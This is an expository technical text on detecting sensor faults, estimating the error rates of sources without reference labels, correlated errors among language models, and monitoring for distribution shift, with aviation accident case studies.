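Raising the noise variance R is the wrong response to a bias, because it only slows the rate at which the error enters the estimate. Suppose the beacon starts reading 3 m too long with no extra scatter. Half of each innovation goes into the estimate, so the average innovation falls from 3 m to 1.5 m, then 0.75 m, then 0.38 m. After a few more readings the innovations look normal, but the estimated position is 3 m wrong. A gradual drift is even harder to detect. If the beacon's error grows by 1 cm per reading, the average innovation never exceeds 2 cm. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by sending false readings that keep the innovations under the limit.

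The usual remedy is to add the bias to the estimated state. The filter then tracks two unknowns, position and bias, and predicts each reading as their sum. To separate them, it needs other information about position that is unaffected by the bias. The beacon reading is 15 m whether the robot is at 12 m with a 3 m bias or at 15 m with no bias, and the wheel encoders can't distinguish the two cases because they measure only changes in position. Detecting a marker at a known place in the corridor would fix the robot's position independently of the beacon, which would let the filter estimate the bias.

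One filter can use both remedies. Candan and Servadio (2026), in *Online Inertia Tensor Identification for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft via Augmented UKF*, simulated a spacecraft approaching the satellite ENVISAT with a camera and a laser ranger. Their filter estimates a constant offset in the measured depth along with the target's position, motion and mass distribution. It adds a little process noise to the offset so the estimate can still change after many readings. It also raises the noise variance of any measurement whose innovation is unexpectedly large, without first averaging over several readings. For the corridor robot, their formula would raise R from 1 to 7 after the single innovation of 3 m. Raising R protects the position estimate from a bad reading, but it also makes the filter slower to learn a real bias, because a sudden bias and a burst of noise look the same at first.

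Detecting a fault is easier than isolating it, which means finding the faulty component. A large innovation shows only that the prediction and the reading disagree. If the robot also has a laser range finder, it can run several filters in parallel, each leaving out a different source. If the innovations return to normal only in the filter that omits the beacon, the beacon is probably at fault. With only two sources, neither filter has a third source to help resolve the disagreement.

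### Discarding outliers before estimating the noise

Many filters ignore any reading whose normalized innovation squared exceeds a limit, a practice called gating. This keeps wild readings out of the position estimate, but it also removes the largest errors from the record. Even if the sensor works correctly and its errors are normally distributed, a 95% gate reduces the variance of the remaining innovations by about 24%. For the corridor robot, the average square falls from 2 to 1.52. Subtracting P then gives a noise variance of 0.52, about half the true value. The filter then gives the beacon more weight and the gate becomes narrower, so it rejects more good readings.

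*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) derives how much gating reduces the variance of accepted innovations in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a 95% gate reduces it by 16%. The reduction depends only on the gate and the number of dimensions, so a system with a 95% gate can correct for it by dividing the average square of the accepted innovations by 0.76 in one dimension or 0.84 in two. Tracking systems that choose the nearest of several candidate readings distort the variance more. With two candidates inside a two-dimensional gate, the chosen one has an average normalized square of 0.91, compared with 2 when readings are neither gated nor selected.

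To test the correction, Or simulated 1,200 tracking runs of 120 steps each, with a 95% gate and a true noise scale of 1. A tuning routine that ignored the gate learned a scale of 0.797, while the corrected routine learned 1.042. The average position error was also lower with the correction (4.1 versus 4.9), but the confidence intervals overlap. A filter without a gate did better than both, with an error of 3.3, because the simulation contained no outliers for a gate to remove. The experiment therefore isolates the bias in the noise estimate but does not show how much the correction helps when the readings include outliers.

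The correction also assumes that the sensor is working normally. Suppose the beacon's squared innovations average 9 but the gate still uses S = 2. The gate then rejects every innovation larger than 2.77 m, and the squares of the accepted ones average only 2.3. Subtracting P gives a noise variance of 1.3, and the correction raises it only to 2.0, so the sensor still looks much better than it is. The rejection rate shows the problem more clearly because it has risen from 5% to 36%. A system that gates its readings should therefore record the rejected ones too.

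### Cameras and laser scanners that shift

A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to thousands of points around a vehicle, and software combines these measurements with camera images. To do this, the software needs an accurate extrinsic calibration, which is the position and orientation of each sensor relative to the other or to the vehicle. Vibration, heat or a knock can shift a sensor and make the calibration wrong, even though both sensors still work. If the scanner turns by 3°, an object 100 m ahead appears about 5 m to one side, in the next lane.

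One way to detect the shift is to project the laser points onto the image and judge whether the two match. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to classify the pair as calibrated or miscalibrated without estimating the correction. They added synthetic alignment errors to recorded drives from the KITTI data set. In the main test, with shifts of 10 to 20 cm and rotations of 0.5° to 1°, the network was right 99.08% of the time. It caught 98.17% of the miscalibrated frames and raised no false alarms. An earlier method caught slightly more, 99.05%, but only 92% of its alarms were correct.

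The test was easier than daily use would be. Calibrated frames had errors below 0.5 cm and 0.1°, miscalibrated frames had much larger ones, and the test included nothing in between. All the frames came from one recorded sequence, so they are far from independent. A harder test altered the camera's internal parameters, such as focal length, though the network had trained only on alignment errors. The network still detected 93% of the errors of 10% to 20%, and 88% of smaller ones. Such faults matter because a routine that can adjust only the alignment may compensate for a wrong focal length by getting the scanner's position wrong.

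A mismatch between two sensors doesn't show which one moved. Turning the scanner 3° one way produces the same relative error as turning the camera 3° the other way. Most correction routines adjust the scanner in either case, so they can miscalibrate a good scanner to match a misaligned camera. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) therefore tests the scanner on its own. When a vehicle drives straight ahead, stationary objects should move straight backwards in the scan. If the scanner has turned by 3°, they also drift sideways by about half a metre for every 10 m of travel. The program estimates how each point moves between scans, and a neural network checks for this pattern.

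The researchers added rotations of 0.5° to 5° to recorded scans from the nuScenes data set. The network detected 90% of the errors above 2° and 80% of the smaller ones. When only one axis was wrong, it caught 96% of errors to the left or right and 93% of errors in roll, but only 25% of errors in pitch, the up-and-down tilt, which shifts all the points in much the same way. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the aligned scans. If 1% of scans came from a misaligned scanner, only about 3% of the network's alarms would be right. A vehicle would have to combine many scans before acting, which helps only if the network's mistakes vary from scene to scene. The method also used the data set's labels to remove moving objects. A vehicle on the road would have to use its own, less reliable detections instead.

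### When to refuse an automatic correction

After detecting a shift, a vehicle could estimate the new alignment and use it immediately. Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, studied when it should not do so. They added mild (0.5° to 2° and 2 to 10 cm) or severe (5° to 10° and 20 to 35 cm) synthetic drift to recorded drives from the Argoverse 2 data set. A conventional optimizer then searched for the alignment that best matched jumps in laser depth to edges in the image.

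For mild drift, the optimizer increased the average rotation error from 1.25° to 6.24° when it used one frame at a time. Foliage, shadows and road texture also create edges in an image, so a wrong alignment can score better than the true one. Combining 20 frames reduced severe rotation errors by 2.5° on average but increased the position error by 18 cm, which a check on rotation alone would have missed.

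The optimizer's confidence was also misleading. Ma and Yan measured how often a helpful correction received higher confidence than a harmful one, where 0.5 is chance. The single-frame method scored 0.75 across all cases, above their target of 0.70, but only 0.51 within the mild cases and 0.65 within the severe ones. Its confidence mostly reflected how far the alignment had drifted, which is a poor guide to whether a particular correction is right.

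The researchers then built a guard that would admit a correction only if repeated searches from different starting points agreed and the result stayed consistent over time. They looked for a suitable threshold on 2,748 candidate corrections from 15 drives. It had to keep the risk of harmful corrections low when the alignment was already right, while still admitting some helpful corrections. No threshold met both conditions. Only 90 of the candidates were helpful, and all 916 that started from a correct alignment made it worse. The guard therefore admitted nothing. On 15 other drives, a program that estimated the vehicle's path produced these average errors:

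| Alignment used | Path error |
|---|---|
| True alignment | 4.52 m |
| Uncorrected | 7.46 m |
| Guarded correction | 7.46 m |
| Every correction applied | 20.47 m |

Refusing every correction avoided 13 m of added error but left the original fault in place. These results come from a weak optimizer and one camera, so they don't rule out automatic correction. They do support an easy test for any correction routine, which is to run it on a system known to be working properly. If the routine changes the calibration much, its corrections need far more scrutiny before the vehicle uses them. The vehicle can still respond to a detected shift by relying less on the combined data, slowing down or asking for service.

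### Judging the estimate from outside

Large navigation programs, which combine several sensors, often report variances that are too small. *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* (Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Engineers tune the assumed noise until the robot performs well, so the variances no longer describe the real errors. The programs also estimate biases in the inertial sensors, and these can become a "dumping ground" for errors from elsewhere. The innovations then look small even though the position is wrong, so adding a bias to the state can make faults harder to detect.

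Lanegger and colleagues tried a test that needs only a program's velocity output. When readings from the inertial sensors conflict with those from the camera, laser scanner or radar, the velocity estimate becomes jittery. The test measures the power of the rapid fluctuations over the past second and raises an alarm when that power exceeds a threshold. They collected 23 minutes of outdoor flight data from one aerial robot and ran three estimators on the data. The failures arose in flight, from causes such as changing light, vibration and fast motion, unlike those in the alignment studies.

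| Estimator | Share of failures caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner (DLIO) | 58% | 84% |
| Camera (RoVIO) | 60% | 71% |
| Radar (RIO) | 51% | 61% |

The researchers chose these thresholds using the labelled failures. They also tried setting the threshold from healthy flight alone, so that 1.5% of healthy readings would exceed it. This worked about as well for the laser estimator, which caught 57% of failures and was right in 86% of its alarms. But failures were common in these flights, and at a failure rate of 1%, only about 28% of its alarms would be right.

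The labels are another weakness. The researchers had no accurate record of the true velocity outdoors, so when two estimators agreed and the third differed by more than 0.2 m/s, they labelled the third as faulty. They labelled segments by hand where several estimators had drifted. All three estimators use inertial measurements, so an error in those measurements could affect them together and make the majority wrong. The test also tends to miss slow drift and complete sensor dropouts, because neither makes the velocity jittery. It is best used alongside innovation tests, which can catch a sudden disagreement before it affects the estimate, and an independent position fix, which can reveal slow drift.

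Some controllers adapt to a faulty sensor without first diagnosing it. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a group of neural networks to control simulated robots. Each network receives a different random subset of the sensor channels, so a broken channel affects only some of them. Each outputs an action and a variance, and a calculation modelled on the Kalman gain combines the actions, giving more weight to networks with lower variance. After every step, the networks adjust towards the combined action, which serves as their training target. The researchers simulated an offset in a sensor reading, a complete sensor failure and gradually increasing noise. They report that the controllers recovered close to their original performance after a sensor shift, while groups in which every network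 received all the channels did not recover.

The method works only if networks with bad inputs output high variance. Its weighting also depends on the order in which the program combines the networks. If four networks output equal variance, the last one gets half the total weight and the first gets an eighth, so a wrong network with low variance has a large effect if it comes last. The controller may learn to act well despite a broken sensor, but it produces no estimate of that sensor's error rate, which another program using the same sensor would still need.

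## Estimating error rates by comparing sources with one another

Many systems have several sources and no reference to check them against, as Lanegger and colleagues had with their three velocity estimators. They do have a record of which sources agreed on which questions. That record is enough to work out how often each source is wrong, provided the sources err independently. If they share errors, the calculation gives wrong error rates, and the record alone may not reveal the problem.

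### Three sources and no reference

Suppose three tools answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that the correct answer is yes for half the questions, and that each tool is as accurate on that half as on the other. If we code yes as +1 and no as −1, the product of two tools' answers is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree.

Each answer equals the true answer multiplied by +1 if the tool is right and by −1 if it is wrong. When the system multiplies two answers, the true answer appears twice and cancels out, so the product depends only on whether each tool was right. Write a = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is the average of a tool's right-or-wrong factor. If the tools err independently, then

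mean product of tools 1 and 2 = a₁ × a₂.

Let the accuracies be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that the a values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Tools 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, tools 1 and 3 on 66%, and tools 2 and 3 on 62%. The mean products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The system knows only these three numbers, but it can combine them so that everything except a₁ cancels:

a₁² = (a₁a₂ × a₁a₃) / (a₂a₃) = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

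So a₁ is 0.8 and the first tool's accuracy is 0.9. The same step gives accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. Two tools would not be enough, because they would give only one product for two unknowns.

On yes-or-no questions, three tools with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would agree with one another exactly as often as three with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the system has to assume that most of its sources are better than chance. It also needs many questions. With 1,000 of them, the 95% margin of error on the first tool's accuracy is about 5 percentage points either way, the same as from checking roughly 145 of its answers against a reference. Using the larger number of unchecked answers is often worthwhile because they take little effort to collect.

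Assuming that sources are equally accurate on yes and no items can make useless sources look reliable. Two useless fault detectors that each report "no fault" at random 90% of the time agree on 82% of items, and the mean product of their answers, coded as +1 and −1, is 0.64. Subtracting each source's average answer before multiplying corrects this by turning the mean product into a covariance, which is zero for these two detectors.

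### Many sources with unequal error rates

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, build a general method on these covariances. Let π be a source's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on yes items and on no items, and let b be the share of yes items minus the share of no items. For two sources i and j that err independently,

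covariance = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

The covariance of any two sources is therefore the product of their v values, where v = √(1 − b²) × (2π − 1) for each source. A matrix of such products has rank one, and its main eigenvector gives the v values, which is why the method is called spectral. Ten sources supply 45 covariances for ten unknowns, so a chance error in one covariance distorts the estimates less than it would with three sources.

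To separate the hit rate from the false-alarm rate, the system also needs b and the source's average answer μ:

hit rate = ½ × (1 + μ + v√((1 − b)/(1 + b))).

For a fault detector with μ = −0.56 and v = 0.68, if 20% of items are faulty, b is −0.6, the square root is 2 and the hit rate is 0.90. If an engineer wrongly assumes that 10% are faulty, the square root becomes 3 and the formula gives a hit rate of 1.24. A hit rate cannot exceed 1, so the engineer would notice this mistake, but a smaller error in the base rate would go unnoticed. Jaffe and colleagues therefore show two ways to estimate b from the sources' answers. One uses products of three sources' answers at a time. The other tries each possible value of b and keeps the one that makes the observed answers most likely. Both require independence among more than two sources at once.

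The estimated error rates can also improve the combined answer by giving more weight to more accurate sources. In one experiment, researchers trained ten classifiers to separate gamma rays from background in a data set of 19,000 telescope events. They trained each classifier on 200 random events and repeated the exercise 30 times. The weighted vote was about 2% more accurate on average than an earlier spectral method, and both clearly beat a simple majority. The classifiers' errors were not exactly independent, so the weighted vote can work despite some dependence, but the experiment doesn't establish how well the estimates of individual error rates hold up under it.

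### Dawid and Skene's method

The most common approach dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization to estimate sources' error rates. The procedure starts with a provisional answer to each question, usually the majority vote, and scores every source against those answers. It then alternates between re-estimating the true answers and re-estimating the error rates.

For the three tools above, the majority answer is right 90.2% of the time, hardly more often than the best tool alone. Scored against the majority answer, the tools appear to be right 89%, 85% and 77% of the time. The two weaker tools' scores are too high because their own votes helped decide that answer.

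Next, the system uses these figures to calculate the probability of each answer. When tools 2 and 3 agree and tool 1 differs, the majority answer has a 0.70 probability of being right. When tools 1 and 2 agree and tool 3 differs, that probability is 0.93. The system then rescores the tools using these probabilities. Tool 1 now gets 0.30 of a point for each question on which it differed from the other two, while tool 3 gets 0.07.

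| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 | Tool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.770 |
| After one revision | 0.878 | 0.824 | 0.724 |
| After two revisions | 0.879 | 0.817 | 0.710 |
| True accuracy | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

Further rounds move the estimates slowly towards the true values. The full method also estimates the base rate and keeps a separate confusion matrix for each source, so it can handle unequal error rates and more than two possible answers. It assumes independent errors and is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the best solution. Jaffe and colleagues suggest starting it from the spectral estimates.

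*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) uses a version that picks the more likely answer for each item instead of keeping a probability. This can stop the procedure from improving its estimates. With the three tools, the majority answer remains the more likely one in every case, so the estimates stay the same as those in the first row of the table.

The experiment used ten classifiers from a public competition, which had marked 16,758 examples as relevant or not, and compared their estimated scores with scores based on 1,000 expert labels. The two sets of scores correlated strongly on three of four measures. A much simpler method generally did as well as expectation-maximization. For each example, it picks one classifier at random and treats its label as correct. It then scores all ten classifiers against the resulting labels, and averages the scores over 1,000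 repetitions. But estimated scores can correlate strongly with the real ones and still give the wrong error rates. Applied to the three tools, random picking would give accuracies of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.76. These are in the right order, which is enough for choosing a tool. They would not help in deciding whether the best tool's answers need checking, because its estimated error rate is twice the true one.

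### Two tests and two populations

Medical researchers often have only two tests for a disease and no certain diagnosis. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can still estimate the error rates of both tests by applying them to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) explains how to use this method for classifiers.

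In each population, the results fall into four groups: both tests positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. If the tests err independently and a share p of the population has the disease, the first group has the size

p × (hit rate A × hit rate B) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate A × false-alarm rate B).

The other groups have similar formulas. Since the four shares add up to 1, each population supplies three independent numbers, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each test, and how common the disease is in each population. If the disease were equally common in both, the second population would supply the same three numbers as the first.

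The model assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. That may hold for a pregnancy test used in two cities, but it would be a poor assumption for GPT-4 when it checks plans, because its error rates changed with the kind of plan.

With two classifiers and one data set, there are five unknowns and three independent numbers, so an engineer has to supply prior estimates. In an invented example from Evans, a classifier had a hit rate of 93% and a specificity of 89% when new, and its owner now fears it has drifted. A second classifier, trained on the same data, had a hit rate of 83% and a specificity of 85%. The two agree on 140 of 150 new items. The method estimates that the first classifier now has a hit rate of 90% and a specificity of 96%, and that the second has improved to 92% and 94%.

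These estimates are suspect. At their original error rates, the two classifiers would agree on about 78% of items if their errors were independent, but they agree on 93%. Either both have become more accurate without retraining, or they make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. The calculation can't account for the second explanation, so it attributes all the extra agreement to accuracy. Evans warns against using classifiers that err for the same reasons and recommends choosing different kinds of algorithm, but different algorithms can still learn from the same bad labels.

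### Rules that correct answers must obey

Without a reference, a system can use logical constraints between answers to different questions, as well as agreement, to detect errors. If one tool gives a city's population as 3 million and another gives its country's population as 2 million, at least one of them is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses such constraints to estimate error rates. Its running example is NELL, a Carnegie Mellon project whose classifiers sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal".

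One method estimates classifiers' error rates using two kinds of constraint between categories. Mutual exclusion means that nothing can belong to both categories, so a phrase can't be both a city and an animal. Subsumption means that one category contains another, so every cat must be an animal. Under mutual exclusion, if a phrase truly is a city and a classifier marks it as an animal, the classifier has made an error. The system isn't given the true categories, so it estimates them together with the error rates. It assigns each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and searches for the values that break the rules least. This problem is convex, which makes the method practical for large collections.

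The reversal problem from the three-tool case appears here too, because the rules that link classifiers to the truth can hold equally well when every true answer and every error rate is reversed. Some constraints rule out the reversed solution. Where they don't, Platanios and colleagues add a weak rule that a classifier's output is probably right. On four real data sets, they report accuracy estimates within a few percent of the true values.

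Unlike counting agreements, checking constraints can expose an error that two sources share, because their matching answers may still break a rule. The system will still miss errors that break no rule. For example, both tools could give the city's population as 1 million instead of 1.5 million without violating any constraint.

### What happens when errors are shared

Suppose tools 1 and 2 keep their accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but start making some of the same mistakes. They now agree on 85% of questions instead of 74%, and their mean product rises from 0.48 to 0.70. The other two products stay the same. The formula for the first tool becomes

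a₁² = (0.70 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.93,

which gives an accuracy of about 0.98. The second tool comes out at 0.86 and the third at 0.67. The estimated error rate of the best tool has fallen from 10% to under 2%, and the one tool that errs independently looks worse than it is. With three products and three unknowns, the figures fit perfectly, so the system gets no warning.

Sources can share errors without copying or resembling one another, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose three unrelated tools are always right on easy questions and right 60% of the time on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each tool's accuracy is 80%. Their errors on the hard questions are independent, but over the whole list their errors are correlated, so the three-source formula estimates each tool's accuracy at 86%. Estimating accuracy separately for easy and hard questions would solve the problem,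 if the system could tell them apart.

Software engineers encountered this effect in the 1980s. A common design for critical systems ran several versions of a program and took the majority output, so that, as Samani and Atkeson put it, the others would overrule a faulty version. The design relied on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without sharing their work, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent.

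### Correlated errors among language models

Language models share training data and often methods, so there is more reason to expect them to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the two models agreed in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

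Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture, so using two good models from different companies is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the companies' models.

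The random baseline is easy to exceed, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would attract unrelated models too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that preserves each model's preference for certain option positions. It compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and shared wrong answers tended to be ones that the models gave consistently. This evidence is only exploratory, and one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead estimates a baseline for each question from all the models outside the pair, which directly accounts for tempting wrong answers.

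A shared error can mislead a system that relies on agreement, whether the error comes from common training data or from a tempting option, because the wrong answer gets the votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so on at least 6.2% of questions the best model was right and the majority was wrong. A system that scored models against the majority would count the best model's correct answers to those questions as errors.

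Shared errors also affect language-model judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Correcting for a judge's error rates therefore works only if those rates were measured on the model being tested or on one that makes similar errors.

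### Two blocked sensors near Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a check flight at the end of a lease, killing all seven people on board. To keep the aircraft from stalling, its flight computers used three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which air meets the fuselage. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in *Information Sheet I* that two of the vanes stopped moving in level flight and stayed fixed until the end of the flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without properly shielding the sensors, and the water inside them froze.

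The two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2° and 3.8°, which were plausible values for cruising flight. According to the BEA findings reprinted in Albright (2016), the monitoring system gave no warning of this nearly simultaneous blockage at matching values. The pilots later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check that the stall protections would activate, but the blocked sensors had disabled them. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning. The crew then lost control, partly because the stabilizer had moved to its full nose-up position and stayed there. Improvising the check at an unsafe altitude was among the causes of the accident, along with the blocked sensors.

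A later incident shows more directly how two faulty sensors can cause a good one to be rejected. In November 2014, two of the three sensors on an Airbus A321 froze during a climb over Spain. According to the manufacturer's account in the German accident investigators' *Interim Report* (BFU, 2015), the flight computers averaged the three readings and rejected any sensor that differed from the average by more than a threshold. When two sensors are stuck at the same value, the working sensor is twice as far from the average as they are, so it crosses the threshold first.

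As long as the first two sensors passed this test, the computers calculated the angle from those two alone. As the aircraft gained speed, the frozen value exceeded the limit for a safe angle, and the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute after the co-pilot had disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one that was working. The crew levelled off after losing about 4,000 feet, but had to keep pulling back on the control stick. Technicians on the ground suggested from the readings that the first two sensors had frozen. The crew then switched off one of the two affected data units, which disabled the faulty protection, and landed safely.

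### Finding and reducing dependence

An extra source can reveal some shared errors. Four sources can be divided into two pairs in three ways. If all four err independently, multiplying the mean products of the two pairs gives a₁a₂a₃a₄ for every division. Suppose a fourth tool with an accuracy of 0.8 is added to the three in the example, and tools 1 and 2 share errors. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 then gives 0.70 × 0.24 = 0.168, but the other two divisions both give 0.115. The system can infer that either tools 1 and 2 or tools 3 and 4 are dependent, and a fifth tool would let it determine which. It can then add a term for the dependent pair to its model or count the pair as little more than one source.

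This test detects dependence only when it differs between pairs of tools. In the example with easy and hard questions, every pair has the same inflated product, so the tools pass the test even though their estimated accuracies are wrong. The test would also miss a misconception common to all language models.

Web sources are a special case because one site often copies another. Yin, Han and Yu introduced the term truth discovery in 2007 for the problem of choosing between conflicting claims on different websites. Their program, TruthFinder, worked much like Dawid and Skene's procedure. It gave more weight to claims from reliable sites and rated sites by the claims they made. Five copies of one wrong page can mislead such a program. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to detect copying from the claims alone. Its main insight was that sharing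 a false value is much stronger evidence of copying than sharing a true one, since accurate sites agree on true values anyway.

Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct values. Suppose two sites are each wrong on 10% of items, and each item has ten equally likely wrong values. Independent sites give the same wrong value on 0.1% of items. If one site copies 80% of its entries from the other, they share a wrong value on about 8%. Copying therefore makes a shared error 80 times as likely, but a shared correct value only 1.09 times as likely, so one shared error is as much evidence of copying as about fifty shared correct values. The false values are not known at first, so the system alternates between estimating the truth, looking for copying and reducing the weight of suspected copies. A popular misconception can look like copying, but reducing the weight of the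 votes for it is sensible in that case too. Sources that collude can vary their answers to avoid detection.

It is better to start with sources that fail in different ways. Running a calculation in code is a stronger check than asking a second language model, and a company's original filing is a stronger check on its accounts than a second website. The A320 near Perpignan had such a check. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. Ice in the sensors could affect only the first estimate. The two estimates diverged and the system displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it.

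Even well-chosen sources may share errors that nobody foresaw, so a small audit sample is worth keeping wherever a reference exists. In the example with two dependent tools, the method estimates the first tool's accuracy at 0.98, or about two errors in 100 randomly chosen answers, but checking those answers against a reference would reveal about ten.

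## Detecting that reliability has changed

The conditions under which a system measured a source's error rate can change in three ways, each with a different effect on that rate. Some changes can be detected only by checking the source's answers. Suppose a tool sorts a company's customer messages into urgent and routine. It misses 20% of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 5% of the routine ones. If one message in ten is urgent, the tool's overall error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%.

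### Three kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. If half the messages start to arrive in Spanish and the tool is wrong on 15% of those, its error rate rises to about 10.8%. If it is equally accurate in both languages, the rate stays at 6.5%. Without checking any answers, the system can detect the change in language but not whether the error rate has risen.

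In a label shift, the mix of correct answers changes. Suppose a product recall raises the urgent share from 10% to 30%. The tool's error rate rises to 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%, although it is as good at recognising each kind of message as before. The shift is visible in the tool's output, because the tool now flags 27.5% of messages instead of 12.5%. If its hit rate and false-alarm rate are unchanged, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the new urgent share: (0.275 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30.

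In a concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. Suppose the company decides that refund requests, 4% of all messages, now count as urgent. The tool continues to mark them all as routine. Its error rate rises from 6.5% to 10.5%, while the messages and the tool's outputs look the same as before.

Real events often combine these types. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists several causes of covariate shift in autonomous systems, including a camera that starts to produce blurred images, a vision model trained on daytime images but used at night, and a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. In the last case, an input of 20 stands for a different temperature, so the correct output for that input also changes, which makes the case partly a concept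 shift.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single number, such as a tool's confidence score. For every possible score, it compares the share of old scores at or below that value with the share of recent ones, and takes the largest gap. If 60% of old scores but only 35% of recent ones are below 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25. With 100 scores in each set, chance produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time. Repeating the test after every message gives many more chances of a false alarm, so engineers usually run the monitor on data with no shift to set a higher threshold.

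For images and text, a neural network first turns each input into learned features, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. The monitor can then compare the two sets using a measure such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result is near zero when the sets match.

Learned features can also show whether a single input is unusual. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) modelled how the features of a driving system's training images are distributed, then flagged new images whose features were rare in that distribution. Removing the flagged images improved the results of a separate program that labels the parts of a street scene. The flagged images were evidently harder for that program,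 but the monitor can't convert the number of flags into an error rate.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor on four classifiers that score prompts for harmful content. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a classifier's latest scores with reference scores. Each of 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, most of them harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but in 13% of runs it did so before the shift or also raised one on a matching stream with no shift. In the other runs, the average delay was about 40 prompts when the monitor used the latest 100 scores, and 46 when it used the latest 200. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

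The delay also depended on the combination of classifier and shift. With Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, the monitor needed 94 prompts on average to detect a change to Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, but only 28 to detect a change to prompts ending in an adversarial string of characters. A threshold that suits one classifier may therefore work poorly for another. These figures measure how quickly the monitor detects a change in scores, not a fall in accuracy. Even a perfect classifier would trigger the same alarm, because it would also give different scores to harmful prompts.

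### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a tool is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. A fall in average confidence from 94% to 88% would then mean that its error rate had doubled from 6% to 12%. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, point out that neural networks are often poorly calibrated, especially after a shift. Confidence can then stay high while accuracy falls, so the estimate can be wrong when the system most needs it.

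A second approach is to train a check model and count each disagreement with the original model as an error by the original. This works if the check model is right wherever the original is right and gives a different answer wherever the original is wrong. Because both models learn from the same data, the first condition usually holds fairly well, but the second often fails. Shared mistakes then make the original look more accurate than it is, as they did for the tools in the previous section.

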